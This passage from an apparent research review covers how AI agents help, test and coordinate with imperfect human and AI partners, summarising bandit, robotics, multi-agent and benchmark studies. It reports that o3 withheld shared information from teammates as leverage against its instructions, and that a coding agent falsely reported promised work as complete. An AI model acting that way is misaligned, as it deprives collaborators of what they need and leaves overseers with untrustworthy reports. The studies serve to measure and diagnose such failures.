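A partner who is worse on her own can also be easier to help. Suppose every payoff is 1 or 0, and she requests the same option again after a 1 and switches at random after a 0. Alone, this "win-stay, lose-shift" player keeps going back to bad options forever. But each request shows the agent whether the last choice gave a 1 or a 0, so the agent can infer every payoff and do as well as any player could.

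Chan and colleagues tested this in simulations where a recurrent network helped learners choose among four options over 50 rounds. The network's help cut the win-stay, lose-shift player's regret from roughly 7.3 to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner playing alone. Across the learners tested, regret with help was lower when early requests revealed more about the best option ($r = -0.82$).

The table shows how much help changed the total payoff when the agent had trained with the right model of the learner and with two other models.

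| How she learns | Right model | Assumes she knows the best option but slips | Assumes she usually requests the best record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually requests the best record so far | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Requests each option as often as it is likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Favours options that might turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
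| Plans almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

An agent that mistook a learner for an expert who makes occasional mistakes made the result worse in four cases out of five. The crude assumption in the last column was much safer, since it improved the result for all four imperfect learners. Chan and colleagues point out that real people may not learn in any of these ways, and that in many real tasks one choice changes the value of the next.

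In a variant of the game, the agent decides each round whether to act or let its partner act. The trained agents typically first tried the options themselves so that she could see the payoffs, then watched what she chose, and finally settled on their best guess. Unlike in the worked example, an early takeover teaches her something here, because she sees what each choice earned. A cook who watches an agent fill the pot may learn the route the same way, although she gets no practice with the controls.

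### Withholding advice that is never wrong

Help can also change how much attention a partner pays to the agent, even if her skill stays the same. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) gives the example of a driver whose car warns her about collisions as she parks in her own garage for the hundredth time. After enough needless warnings, she may ignore the ones that matter.

In their model, a person makes a series of decisions, each right or wrong. Without advice she is right with probability $q$, which is higher in familiar situations. The advice is always correct, but she follows it only with probability $\theta$, her engagement. With advice, she is therefore right with probability

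$$\theta + (1-\theta)\,q.$$

Her engagement then changes at a rate $\eta$:

- If she gets advice but would have been right without it, $\theta$ falls to $(1-\eta)\theta$.
- If advice saves her from a mistake, or she makes a mistake with or without advice, $\theta$ rises to $\theta + \eta(1-\theta)$.
- If she is right and got no advice, $\theta$ stays the same.

If $\theta$ is 0.9 and $\eta$ is 0.3, five unnecessary warnings in a row lower $\theta$ to 0.15. If she then faces an unfamiliar decision where $q$ is 0.3, she has only a 41% chance of being right with advice, compared with 93% if the agent had not given those warnings.

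Steyvers and Mayer propose a planner that looks several decisions ahead before choosing whether to advise a person. It can observe how familiar each situation is and whether she was right, but has to estimate her engagement. They compared it with constant advice and no advice in a simulated run of 100 decisions, switching between familiar and unfamiliar situations every 20. She was right 91% of the time with the planner, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. In further simulations with the same skill and engagement settings, the averages were 86.6%, 83.6% and 65.1%, so the planner's advantage over constant advice averaged about three percentage points.

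Keeping quiet in familiar situations was an easy choice in these simulations, because she never made a mistake there and advice could only do harm. When Steyvers and Mayer lowered her familiar success rate to 90%, the planner still advised only about half the time, giving up some chances to prevent mistakes so that it could keep her attention. At 80% it advised every time. The planner's advantage over constant advice was largest, at six points, when engagement changed slowly, because she took longer to start listening again.

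The pattern is plausible but has not been tested with people. Steyvers and Mayer assume that the person can tell what she would have decided without advice, and that she becomes more attentive after ignoring good advice and failing. They also assume that she never turns the system off for good. If she could, unnecessary advice would be much more harmful. Because $q$ stays fixed, the planner gains nothing by withholding advice to let her practise. In *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) model a system that encourages people to keep up tasks such as physiotherapy exercises. They make the stronger assumption that each intervention's effect on a person's patience or sense of burden is gone by the next step.

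### Finding out whether a partner will change course

A partner may also change her plan in response to the agent while the agent is changing its own. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* calls this co-adaptation. It matters when the partner is set on a plan even though a better one is available. She will be left with the worse plan if the agent always gives way, but she may lose trust in the agent if it never does.

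*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) gives the example of a person and a robot who carry a table together and can turn it clockwise or anticlockwise. If they disagree, the person may switch to the robot's direction at the next timestep. The person's adaptability is the probability of switching.

When the robot disagrees with her to try to persuade her, it can also estimate her adaptability from what she does next. Suppose it starts by considering the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 equally likely, so its average estimate is 0.5. If she insists once, the estimate falls to 0.25, and if she insists again, it falls to 0.17.

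Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, applied this to a robot arm that clears two bottles from a table while a person steers with a joystick. In the table-carrying task, the robot has to give way to a stubborn partner to finish, because the table won't move while they pull in opposite directions. But in the bottle task only the robot moves the arm, so a robot rewarded only for the result would ignore the joystick. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore added a penalty for disagreement. The better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, and each timestep of disagreement subtracted 0.32, so insisting on the better bottle was worthwhile only if the person was likely to agree within about three timesteps.

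The researchers asked 51 participants which bottle they wanted first, then made the other one the better choice. One version of the robot always went for the better bottle, another always helped people get the one they wanted, and the third estimated how adaptable each person was and chose accordingly. With the third version, nine of 16 people were steering towards the better bottle by the last of three trials. With the second version, 15 of 17 people kept their original choice throughout.

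Teams with the adaptive robot scored significantly higher than teams whose robot always gave way (p = 0.001), but lower than teams whose robot never did. People also trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that never gave way (p = 0.010). Their trust in it didn't differ significantly from trust in the robot that always gave way, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. The comparison with the robot that never gave way may also be unfair, because the researchers told people in the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but don't report giving the third group this warning. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a 2017 summary of this line of work, also reports better performance and comparable trust for joint carrying and social navigation.

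Adaptability measures willingness to switch, which is different from ability. The robot allows for noise in the joystick signal, so one slip changes its estimate only a little. But a person who wants to follow the robot but keeps pushing the stick the wrong way will look stubborn, and the robot will go along with a choice she is trying to abandon.

### Why no agent can learn to cooperate with every partner

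The robot's estimate works because the robot assumes a particular rule for how people change. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies in Repeated Games* that without any such assumption, an agent can't be sure of learning to cooperate.

One obstacle is a partner who never forgives. Suppose an agent and its partner are cooks who each choose one of two pots every round. They earn 2 if they choose the same pot and 0 if they don't. The partner can also work alone, which earns them 1 whatever the agent does. One partner uses the left pot until the agent first chooses the right one, then works alone forever. Another does the same with the pots reversed. The agent can't tell them apart before its first choice, and it can't undo a wrong one. Choosing a pot at random and sticking with it yields 1.5 per round on average, although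 the agent could earn 2 with either partner if it knew which one it had.

Loftin and Oliehoek then exclude such grudges. They consider only "open-ended" partners, with whom any fixed action earns the same long-run average whenever the agent commits to it, whatever it did before. Even so, no learning method works with all of them. In a game where both players pick one of $N$ actions and earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, every method has some open-ended partner with whom its average payoff falls short of the best fixed action's by at least

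$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N} - \delta\right)^2,$$

where $\delta$ can be as small as we like. With three actions, the guaranteed shortfall is only about 0.06 per round. With ten it is 0.32, and it approaches 0.5 as $N$ grows.

To see why, suppose the actions are $N$ counter tiles where the cooks can hand over an onion, and the partner knows how the agent learns. If the agent eventually settles on one tile, she picks tiles at random until it has almost certainly done so. For at least one tile, the chance that the agent settled on it was at most $1/N$. She then uses that tile whenever the agent used it in the previous round, and otherwise keeps picking at random. An agent that has settled on any other tile earns $1/N$ per round on average forever, though it could have averaged 1 by staying on the tile she chose.

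If the agent never stops trying new tiles, she works out how long it is likely to stay on its current one. She picks tiles at random for that long and plans to join the agent afterwards, but by then it has nearly always moved. The agent averages about $1/N$, whereas it would have averaged 1 by staying on any one tile. If the agent might either settle or keep exploring, she chooses whichever of these two strategies makes it lose more.

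Even a fairly sensible partner can cause a similar difficulty. Suppose she uses whichever tile the agent has used most often so far. After 100 rounds on the left tile, the agent would have to use the right tile for 101 rounds before she followed. The longer they have worked together, the longer the agent needs to test a change.

Loftin and Oliehoek discuss several restrictions on partners that might make learning possible:

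- **A fixed testing time.** Each of the agent's strategies shows its long-run value within a set number of rounds, whatever happened before. Existing methods can then avoid any long-run shortfall. This holds, for example, if she reacts only to the agent's last few actions.
- **Adapting only for a reason.** She uses a complicated strategy only if she expects it to earn more than every simpler one. A partner who is sure that the agent will use the left pot then has no reason to plan a grudge.
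- **Limited levels of reasoning.** Partners at the lowest level follow a fixed strategy, and those at each higher level respond as well as they can to players at lower levels.

They leave it to later work to find methods with guarantees under the last two. The result also concerns a worst case over endless play. If the agent isn't guaranteed to settle, the partner in the proof may need a strategy that no computer could calculate, and we don't yet know whether some method works with every partner that a computer could imitate. The proof therefore doesn't show that the agent will fail with an ordinary cook, but it does mean that its designers have to assume something about how she adapts.

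### Training with partners who adapt

*NestRL* builds limited levels into training. Its kitchen has three recipes, each needing one ingredient from either side. At level 0, hand-designed players each stick to one recipe. Level-1 players train with several of these and learn to follow whichever recipe their partner has chosen. The agent trains at level 2 with level-1 partners. The players at each level stay frozen while the next level trains, so the agent and its partners can't develop private signals. Agents that learned together, by contrast, succeeded in 100% of episodes with their own training partners but in only about 19% with partners from other runs.

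The researchers then tested the agents with new level-1 partners. They also used both ways of training on several earlier methods that adapt to a partner using the history of play.

| Method | Success after training with fixed partners | Success after training with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL's own design | 63% | 82% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
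| LIAMx | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |

Every method did better after training with adaptive partners, and three of them then beat NestRL's design. The choice of training partners therefore seems to matter more than how the agent represents them. However, the baseline scores vary with the set-up. In a smaller test with eight partners, *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) reports 90% for nested training and 57.5% for the best alternative, while LIAM completed no tasks.

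Level-1 players usually waited to see what a fixed partner was making, and committed to a recipe after the partner did in 85.5% of episodes. The level-2 agent learned that its partners wait, so it committed first in 79.6% of episodes, and its partner usually followed. Agents trained only with fixed partners committed first less than half the time. When both players are prepared to follow, they can wait for each other or switch back and forth between recipes.

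In a harder test, each partner could make only some of the recipes. The agent succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 28% to 41% for the earlier methods, which in this test had trained only with fixed partners. The agent had learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it, in effect testing whether the partner could make that dish. Partners who could make it picked up the matching ingredient after a median of 12 timesteps, while those who couldn't took 29 to pick up an ingredient. The test is easy to do, but the agent didn't always act on the result. When it had guessed wrong, it switched recipes only 61% of the time, and only 21% of the episodes in which it switched succeeded.

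Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, also train an agent with partners who can follow only some of the possible plans. They point out that an agent trained only with fixed partners learns to accept any plan, however poor, because it has never seen a partner change. In an example from an earlier version of *ConventionPlay* (2026), the agent heads for the best goal first. If an adaptive partner doesn't join it there, the agent tries the second-best goal, and the partner follows. If the partner is fixed, the agent makes an attempt and then goes along with the partner.

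In both projects the partners can change their plans but not their skills. A cook who can't make the tomato dish at the start of an episode still can't at the end, so the agent has no reason to help her practise it. An agent trained with these methods learns when to lead and when to follow, but not when to spend time improving a partner's skills as in the worked example.

*NestRL* also reports a study in which 25 people each played two five-episode rounds with the nested agent and two with PACE. Teams delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes with the nested agent and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). The nested agent's success rate rose within a round while PACE's stayed flat, and people rated the nested agent as more adaptive. PACE had apparently trained only with fixed partners for this comparison. In simulation, PACE did as well as NestRL's own design once it had trained with adaptive partners,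 so the nested agent's advantage with people may also come mainly from its training partners.

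## How language-model agents handle unreliable colleagues

Language-model agents mostly work with colleagues through messages, where a mistake can look like a good answer, whereas an agent in a cooking game can see its partner's mistakes on the counter. A colleague may answer the wrong question, leave out a detail the agent needs, or not reply at all. The agent often can't take over, because only the colleague has access to the records. Much like a cook in Forced Coordination, it can then compensate mainly by assisting the colleague, which here means asking again more precisely. But it will do this only if it notices that something is wrong with the reply.

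### A thousand tasks with one faulty colleague

*Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnCoBench, a benchmark that measures how well agents handle unreliable colleagues. In one task, the agent has to find out whether any of three candidates qualifies to run a mine and, if so, calculate that person's relocation package. A candidate must meet five conditions, including 12 years of underground experience and a background clearance for March 2026. Another language model plays the seven colleagues who hold the records. In each round, the agent can question one or more colleagues or wait. Only Marcus Vance qualifies, and his package is 60,000 Australian dollars (45,000 + 15,000).

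A language model drafted the scenarios, and a program filled in the facts and checked that they allowed exactly one answer. The program also hid each necessary colleague's facts in turn and tried every possible value for them, to make sure the answer was uncertain without them. A separate model then had to solve each task three times from the complete records. Of 1,296 candidate tasks, 1,000 passed.

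Each task has four versions with the same question and the same correct answer. In the reliable version, every colleague answers properly. In the other three, one necessary colleague makes a mistake:

- In the misaligned version, it reports on the wrong place, period or measure. Asked about Vance's March clearance, it replies that he did not pass in April, which would wrongly rule him out.
- In the incomplete version, its reply is true but too vague. It says that Vance has between 5 and 30 years of experience, which doesn't settle whether he has 12.
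- In the missed version, it overlooks the first request.

In every version, the agent can still get the right evidence by asking for it. The table shows how often eight of the thirteen models got both the decision and the number right.

| Agent | Reliable | Misaligned | Incomplete | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 98.8% | 91.2% | 99.3% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
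| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% | 74.1% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 45.8% | 77.0% | 97.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 99.1% | 45.5% | 90.5% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6% | 14.5% | 73.8% | 89.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.4% | 11.6% | 64.6% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 7.7% | 47.5% | 76.1% |

Most models coped well when a colleague didn't reply, which is easy to notice. Misaligned replies reduced accuracy the most for nearly all models, and a model's accuracy with reliable colleagues did not predict the size of the drop well. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more accurate than Claude Opus 5 when every colleague was reliable, but only about half as accurate as Opus 5 when one reply was misaligned.

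### Whether the agent asks again

The conversation records suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol's main problem was often not questioning its colleague's reply. With a misaligned colleague, it followed up in 46.6% of tasks and was right in 45.8%, while Claude Opus 5 followed up in 90.8% and was right in 90.7%. If nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct answers came from tasks where it followed up, it was right in about 98% of those tasks, much the same as with reliable colleagues, so its reasoning was evidently good enough once it had the right facts.

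The two figures match less closely task by task. Huang and colleagues judged that Claude Opus 5 recovered the missing fact and then reached the right answer in only 78.5% of its conversations. It got about another 12% of tasks right in some other way.

An agent can ask more questions and still do worse if they are the wrong ones. With a misaligned colleague, Muse-Glimmer-30B averaged 4.30 rounds per task, compared with 3.99 for Claude Opus 5, but got only half as many answers right. With a colleague who missed the first request, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always recovered, but it took almost five rounds, compared with just over three for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol spent much of the extra time waiting without sending a new request.

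Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Huang and colleagues gave six models hints after the faulty exchange. The least specific hint was only that one exchange needed fixing. More specific hints added which exchange it was, then what was wrong with it, then what to do about it. None revealed the answer. When the replies were misaligned, more specific hints brought four models close to their accuracy with reliable colleagues. These models could therefore repair the fault, but they hadn't found it or chosen the right repair on their own. Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3.5-9B stayed far below their accuracy with reliable colleagues even when told what to do, so poor reasoning or trouble carrying out the repair must also play a part for them. The experiment didn't include GPT-5.6 Sol, so the evidence that it mainly failed to follow up comes only from its conversations.

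A general warning that some colleagues might be unreliable barely helped. When the researchers gave it to four of the weaker models in advance, accuracy with a single faulty colleague changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. Gemma 4 31B rose from 11.6% to 13.8% with misaligned replies. This makes sense if the difficulty lies in checking each reply against the question. An agent that knows a colleague may be wrong can still fail to notice that a reply is about April when it asked about March.

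Agents had even more trouble with several faults at once. In a mixed version, one colleague gave a misaligned reply, another left out a value and a third missed the request. If each fault had removed the same proportion of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct answers as it did alone, the model would have scored about 35%, but it scored 19.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 45.2%, compared with the 66% expected from the same calculation. One possible reason is that an agent that has just dealt with an obvious fault, such as a missing reply, treats the rest of its evidence as sound.

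### When the agent knows how often a colleague fails

An agent that knows its colleague is unreliable still has to decide how much to guard against mistakes. Chu and Huang test this decision separately. The instructions in their 324 scenarios state how the colleagues perform, what each action costs and what the agent will learn from it. Seven models played each scenario once, making three decisions in a row. The researchers compared these decisions with the best ones according to the expected-cost formula given earlier.

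In one scenario, a colleague does a small job of type X, then a job of type Y, then a larger job of type X. For each job, the agent can delegate for free or pay for a backup that always succeeds. The colleague has a 70% chance of being good at X, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it succeeds 30% of the time. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the colleague's skill at X, making it equally likely to be good or bad.

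If the colleague succeeds at the first job, the chance that it is good at X rises to 0.875. The software change then lowers this to $0.6 \times 0.875 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.725$, so the colleague has a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the last job. Failure costs 12, so delegating has an expected cost of 3.18, just under the backup's fee of 3.5. If the colleague fails at the first job, its chance of succeeding at the last one is only 51%. Delegating has an expected cost of 5.88, so the agent should pay for the backup. The colleague's result on the Y job doesn't affect this choice, because its skill at Y is independent of its skill at X.

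| Agent | All three decisions best | Needless tests (of 32) | Saved now instead of learning (of 15) | Helped the wrong contributor (of 74) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 15 | 10 |
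| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 8 | 2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol came first by a wide margin in Chu and Huang's study, although it missed more than half of the misaligned replies in UnCoBench. The most likely explanation is that Chu and Huang tell the agent how its colleague may fail and list the possible responses, so the agent has to judge how much the fault matters but doesn't have to detect it.

The other models usually adjusted in the right direction after seeing a colleague's work, but often went too far. In one scenario, the agent should keep a colleague's ordinary contract after good work and switch to a more expensive performance contract after bad work. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after good work and an even more protective guaranteed contract after bad work. A test that checked only whether they became more cautious after bad work would have missed this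 error.

### Tests that cost more than they save

As the earlier example of a test round showed, finding out more about a partner is valuable only if it can change what the agent does. Chu and Huang measure a test's benefit before its fee as

$$B(a) = Q_1(h, \text{skip}) - \left[Q_1(h, a) - c_a\right],$$

where $a$ is the test, $c_a$ is its fee and $Q_1$ is the expected total cost from the first decision onwards. The agent should buy a test only if $B(a)$ is greater than $c_a$.

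In 74 scenarios, the agent could test either of two contributors before starting work, knowing that one of them might later be replaced. In 32 of these scenarios no test was worth its fee, but the models together bought 108 tests in them. All but one were of the contributor who was certain to stay. The mistake is understandable, because what the agent learns about that contributor remains useful, but the fee was still too high. In an archive task, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that would save only 0.046 later.

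Most of these errors were clear-cut. $B(a)$ was zero for 61 of the 108 tests, so those tests offered no benefit.

Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 8 of 42 scenarios, so telling it to check less often would have made some of its decisions worse.

### Learning from ordinary work and choosing whom to help

An agent can often learn about a colleague without paying for a test, by dividing the work so that it can see how well the colleague performs. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice cost slightly more upfront but gave the agent information that saved more later, as with the two route advisers described earlier. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the immediate saving instead in all 15 scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 14.

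Seven of these scenarios had a matching version in which the agent could pay for an explicit audit. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly bought one in all seven, so it didn't undervalue information in general. But when it could get the same kind of information by assigning work differently, it chose the immediate saving every time. A designer who saw only its choices about audits might overestimate how good it was at learning about its colleagues.

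Helping the wrong contributor was a rarer error. In the assembly task described earlier, where helping the stronger contributor costs less overall, Claude Sonnet 5 helped the weaker one. This raised the weaker one's chance of success from 0.55 to 0.775, while the same help would have raised the stronger one's from 0.69 to about 0.85. An agent that always helps whoever is weakest will make this mistake whenever later work depends more on someone else.

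### Why exact probabilities caused new errors

Some wrong decisions might come from wrong estimates of a colleague's ability. To check, Chu and Huang repeated 24 scenarios and gave the models the exact probability of each hidden state at every decision. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones.

Giving an agent the correct probabilities can fix an error only if the agent's own estimate caused it. In the X and Y example, the message after a successful first job lists four combinations of skills and their probabilities. The agent has to add two of them to get 0.725, the chance that the colleague is good at X. Delegating is right whenever that chance is above about 0.68, but to work this out the agent has to convert 0.725 into a 73.5% chance of success, multiply the chance of failure by 12 and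 compare the result with 3.5. An agent that skipped this calculation and felt 0.725 was too risky for an important job would now use the backup, even if it had delegated before.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because Chu and Huang counted the changes without looking for their causes. Each scenario also ran only once in each condition, so some decisions might have changed even without the extra information. Qwen3.8 27B seemed to gain most, with perfect results in 20 scenarios instead of 12. Among the decisions that could be compared because they followed the same history, it corrected eight, but six of those corrections replaced answers that the scoring program could not read, so they are weak evidence of how the model used probabilities.

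### Colleagues who could help but don't

A language-model colleague may also fail to share information, either because it doesn't understand what to do (a failure of competence) or because it holds back (a failure of cooperation). Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to separate the two with ten copies of the same model, which worked together for 20 rounds. Each copy always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces of information, and had to get the missing pieces from the others. There was no penalty for sending a piece, the sender kept the piece too, and the researchers instructed every copy to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks by always asking, sharing and submitting promptly.

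The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system sent every necessary request, and the models decided whether to answer. In the other, it answered every request truthfully, and the models decided what to ask for and when to submit. The table shows the share of the 204 tasks completed. The last column shows how often the model's private notes contained openly uncooperative language, such as a plan to withhold information or use it as leverage.

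| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic sharing | Notes with uncooperative language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | 0.1% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 39% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information well but was bad at asking for it and submitting. o3 worked almost perfectly when the system shared information for it, but otherwise it treated information as something to bargain with, even though it gained nothing by withholding it. This suggests that Gemini 2.5 Flash has low ability at part of the task, while o3 behaves as though it has a different goal.

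o3-mini doesn't fit either description. Yadav and colleagues count it as uncooperative because it did badly with automatic requests, but its notes almost never mention holding back, and it did much better when it wrote its own requests. Automatic requests multiplied the number of messages per completed task by about five. o3-mini then answered fewer of them and submitted only 61% of the tasks that it had the information to finish, down from 95%. It may simply have been overwhelmed, so this test can mistake a colleague with too many messages for one who won't help.

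The remedies also overlap. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the maximum. Spelling out the three steps of asking, sharing and submitting raised it by 83%. GPT-5-mini, which also looked uncooperative in the test, gained more from the instructions (99%) than from the bonus (75%). An agent that isn't sure why a colleague is holding back could therefore reasonably start with clear instructions, which improved the average output of all eight models tested.

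### Coding agents that share a project

Both partners can also be unreliable at once. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks based on real open-source software. In each task, the two agents had to add different but compatible features to the same code, which usually required changes to overlapping parts. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. A pair succeeded only if the merged code passed the tests for both features.

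Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time when they worked in pairs to write two features, roughly half as often as a single agent assigned both. By this measure, taking over the whole job worked better than dividing it. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem with teamwork, because the lone agent could read both feature descriptions while each member of a pair saw only its own. It also leaves out any time a pair saves by working in parallel.

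Messages between the agents reduced conflicts between the two sets of changes but made no significant difference to success. Pairs that sent a plan in the first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for other pairs, and pairs that avoided conflicts mentioned specific line numbers more often. But agreeing on who edits which lines doesn't ensure that the two pieces of code will work together. In one case, the agents divided the lines correctly and still failed because they never discussed which values their code should use.

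Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why they failed. In 42%, one agent had clearly said what it was doing, but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported the work complete, but the check was missing from the merged code. In the remaining 26%, communication failed, as when an agent left a direct question unanswered.

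In UnCoBench, a broken promise is harder to deal with than a vague reply, because an agent can't see its partner's copy of the code. The researchers suggest that agents paste the relevant code into their messages so that their partners can check it. They also suspect, but didn't test, that training language models to distrust claims they can't verify makes them worse at working with a colleague whose work they can't see.

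This study and the one by Yadav and colleagues both used models from 2025, so newer agents may do better. The kinds of failure will probably persist longer than the exact rates.

### Scripted colleagues and real people

None of these four studies used a human colleague. In Chu and Huang's study, the colleagues were only stated probabilities. The colleagues in UnCoBench were language models following a script, which made a fault easy to repair once the agent had found it. The other two studies used live models, but mostly paired each model with copies of itself. *CollabBench* (2026) adds some variety by having a language model play teammates with different profiles, and treats work with real people as a separate question.

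The studies also can't show how often such faults happen in practice. The researchers deliberately put a fault in every unreliable version of an UnCoBench task. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) gives the same caution about its own tests of paired coding agents, which use only tasks that require coordination.

People's mistakes may be harder to notice. In the mine example, the misaligned reply names the wrong month, so the agent can catch the mistake just by comparing the reply with the question. A busy person who had looked at the April record might write only that Vance didn't pass. The agent would then have to decide whether to check a reply that showed no sign of a mistake.

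People may also be harder to correct. Someone who has misunderstood what the agent wants may well give the same wrong answer when asked again. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reply has a 10% chance of being wrong, that the agent loses 10 points by acting on a wrong reply, and that it loses 0.5 points by asking again. If asking again always fixes the mistake, it prevents an average loss of 1.0 points, so the agent should ask. If asking again fixes only 40% of mistakes, it prevents an average loss of 0.4 points, so the agent should accept the reply or look for the information elsewhere.

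Chu and Huang cite earlier research showing that intrusive oversight can reduce a collaborator's effort. A person who gets many needless queries may also start to skim them. A scripted colleague answers the tenth question as carefully as the first, so tests with scripted colleagues will tend to favour agents that ask too much.

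## When people rely too much on an AI teammate

A person who works with an AI agent also has to judge how well it can do its part. She will accept work she should have checked if she overestimates the agent, and waste time redoing work that was fine if she underestimates it.

### Too much reliance and too little

Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means depending on a teammate less than its reliability warrants. Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations instead of looking for other evidence, or to assume that all is well because the system hasn't raised an alarm.

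Accepting a wrong answer isn't always over-reliance, because checking takes effort. Suppose the agent's work is wrong with probability $e$ and each mistake costs $L$. A check costs $c$ and catches a share $d$ of the mistakes. The person should check when

$$e\,d\,L > c.$$

With invented figures of $L = 10$, $d = 0.8$ and $c = 0.3$, she should check if the agent is wrong more than 3.75% of the time. If it is wrong 5% of the time but she believes the figure is 1%, she skips checks that would each save her an average of 0.1 after subtracting the cost of checking. If the figure is 1%, she is right to skip them, even though some mistakes will get through. Calibrated reliance means relying on, checking or helping a partner to the degree that minimises expected cost given the evidence.

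A team can do worse than its better member when the person can't tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people saw a case and the AI's prediction, then made the decision themselves. The table shows two of the experiment's tasks.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
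|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People scored 69% on the hotel reviews, but would have scored 73% if they had accepted every AI prediction. For every hundred reviews, they must therefore have overturned four more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones. On balance, they under-relied on the AI, although they may also have accepted many of its wrong answers.

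We can roughly estimate how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's by assuming that the two made mistakes independently and that people kept any answer on which both agreed. For about 48% of the reviews, one would then have been right and the other wrong. People would have picked the right answer in 60% of those cases, while always siding with the AI would have been right in 69%. With the birds, they would have picked the right answer in 86% of such cases, while always trusting themselves would have been right in 61%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, which fits both results.

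To tell over-reliance from under-reliance, researchers have to measure separately how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, because team accuracy combines the two errors.

### Teams compared with their better member

The 2024 paper is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier experiments. It measures differences with Hedges' $g$, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, adjusted for small samples. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with an almost entirely new set of studies, all about generative AI.

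| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI | 420 papers on generative AI |
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with its better member | −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (95% interval −0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind the better-member comparison | 370 | 171 |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than alone, but the team did worse than its better member would have done alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its most recent studies, from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to think the team's shortfall was fading. The 2026 figures don't support that, but they don't show that teams are getting worse either, since the two intervals overlap a good deal.

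In the 2024 results, these losses seem to come at least as much from people rejecting good advice as from relying on the AI too much. Teams beat both members when the person alone was better than the AI ($g = 0.46$), but did worse than the AI when the AI alone was better ($g = -0.54$). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. If such a team is less accurate than its AI, the person has overturned more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones.

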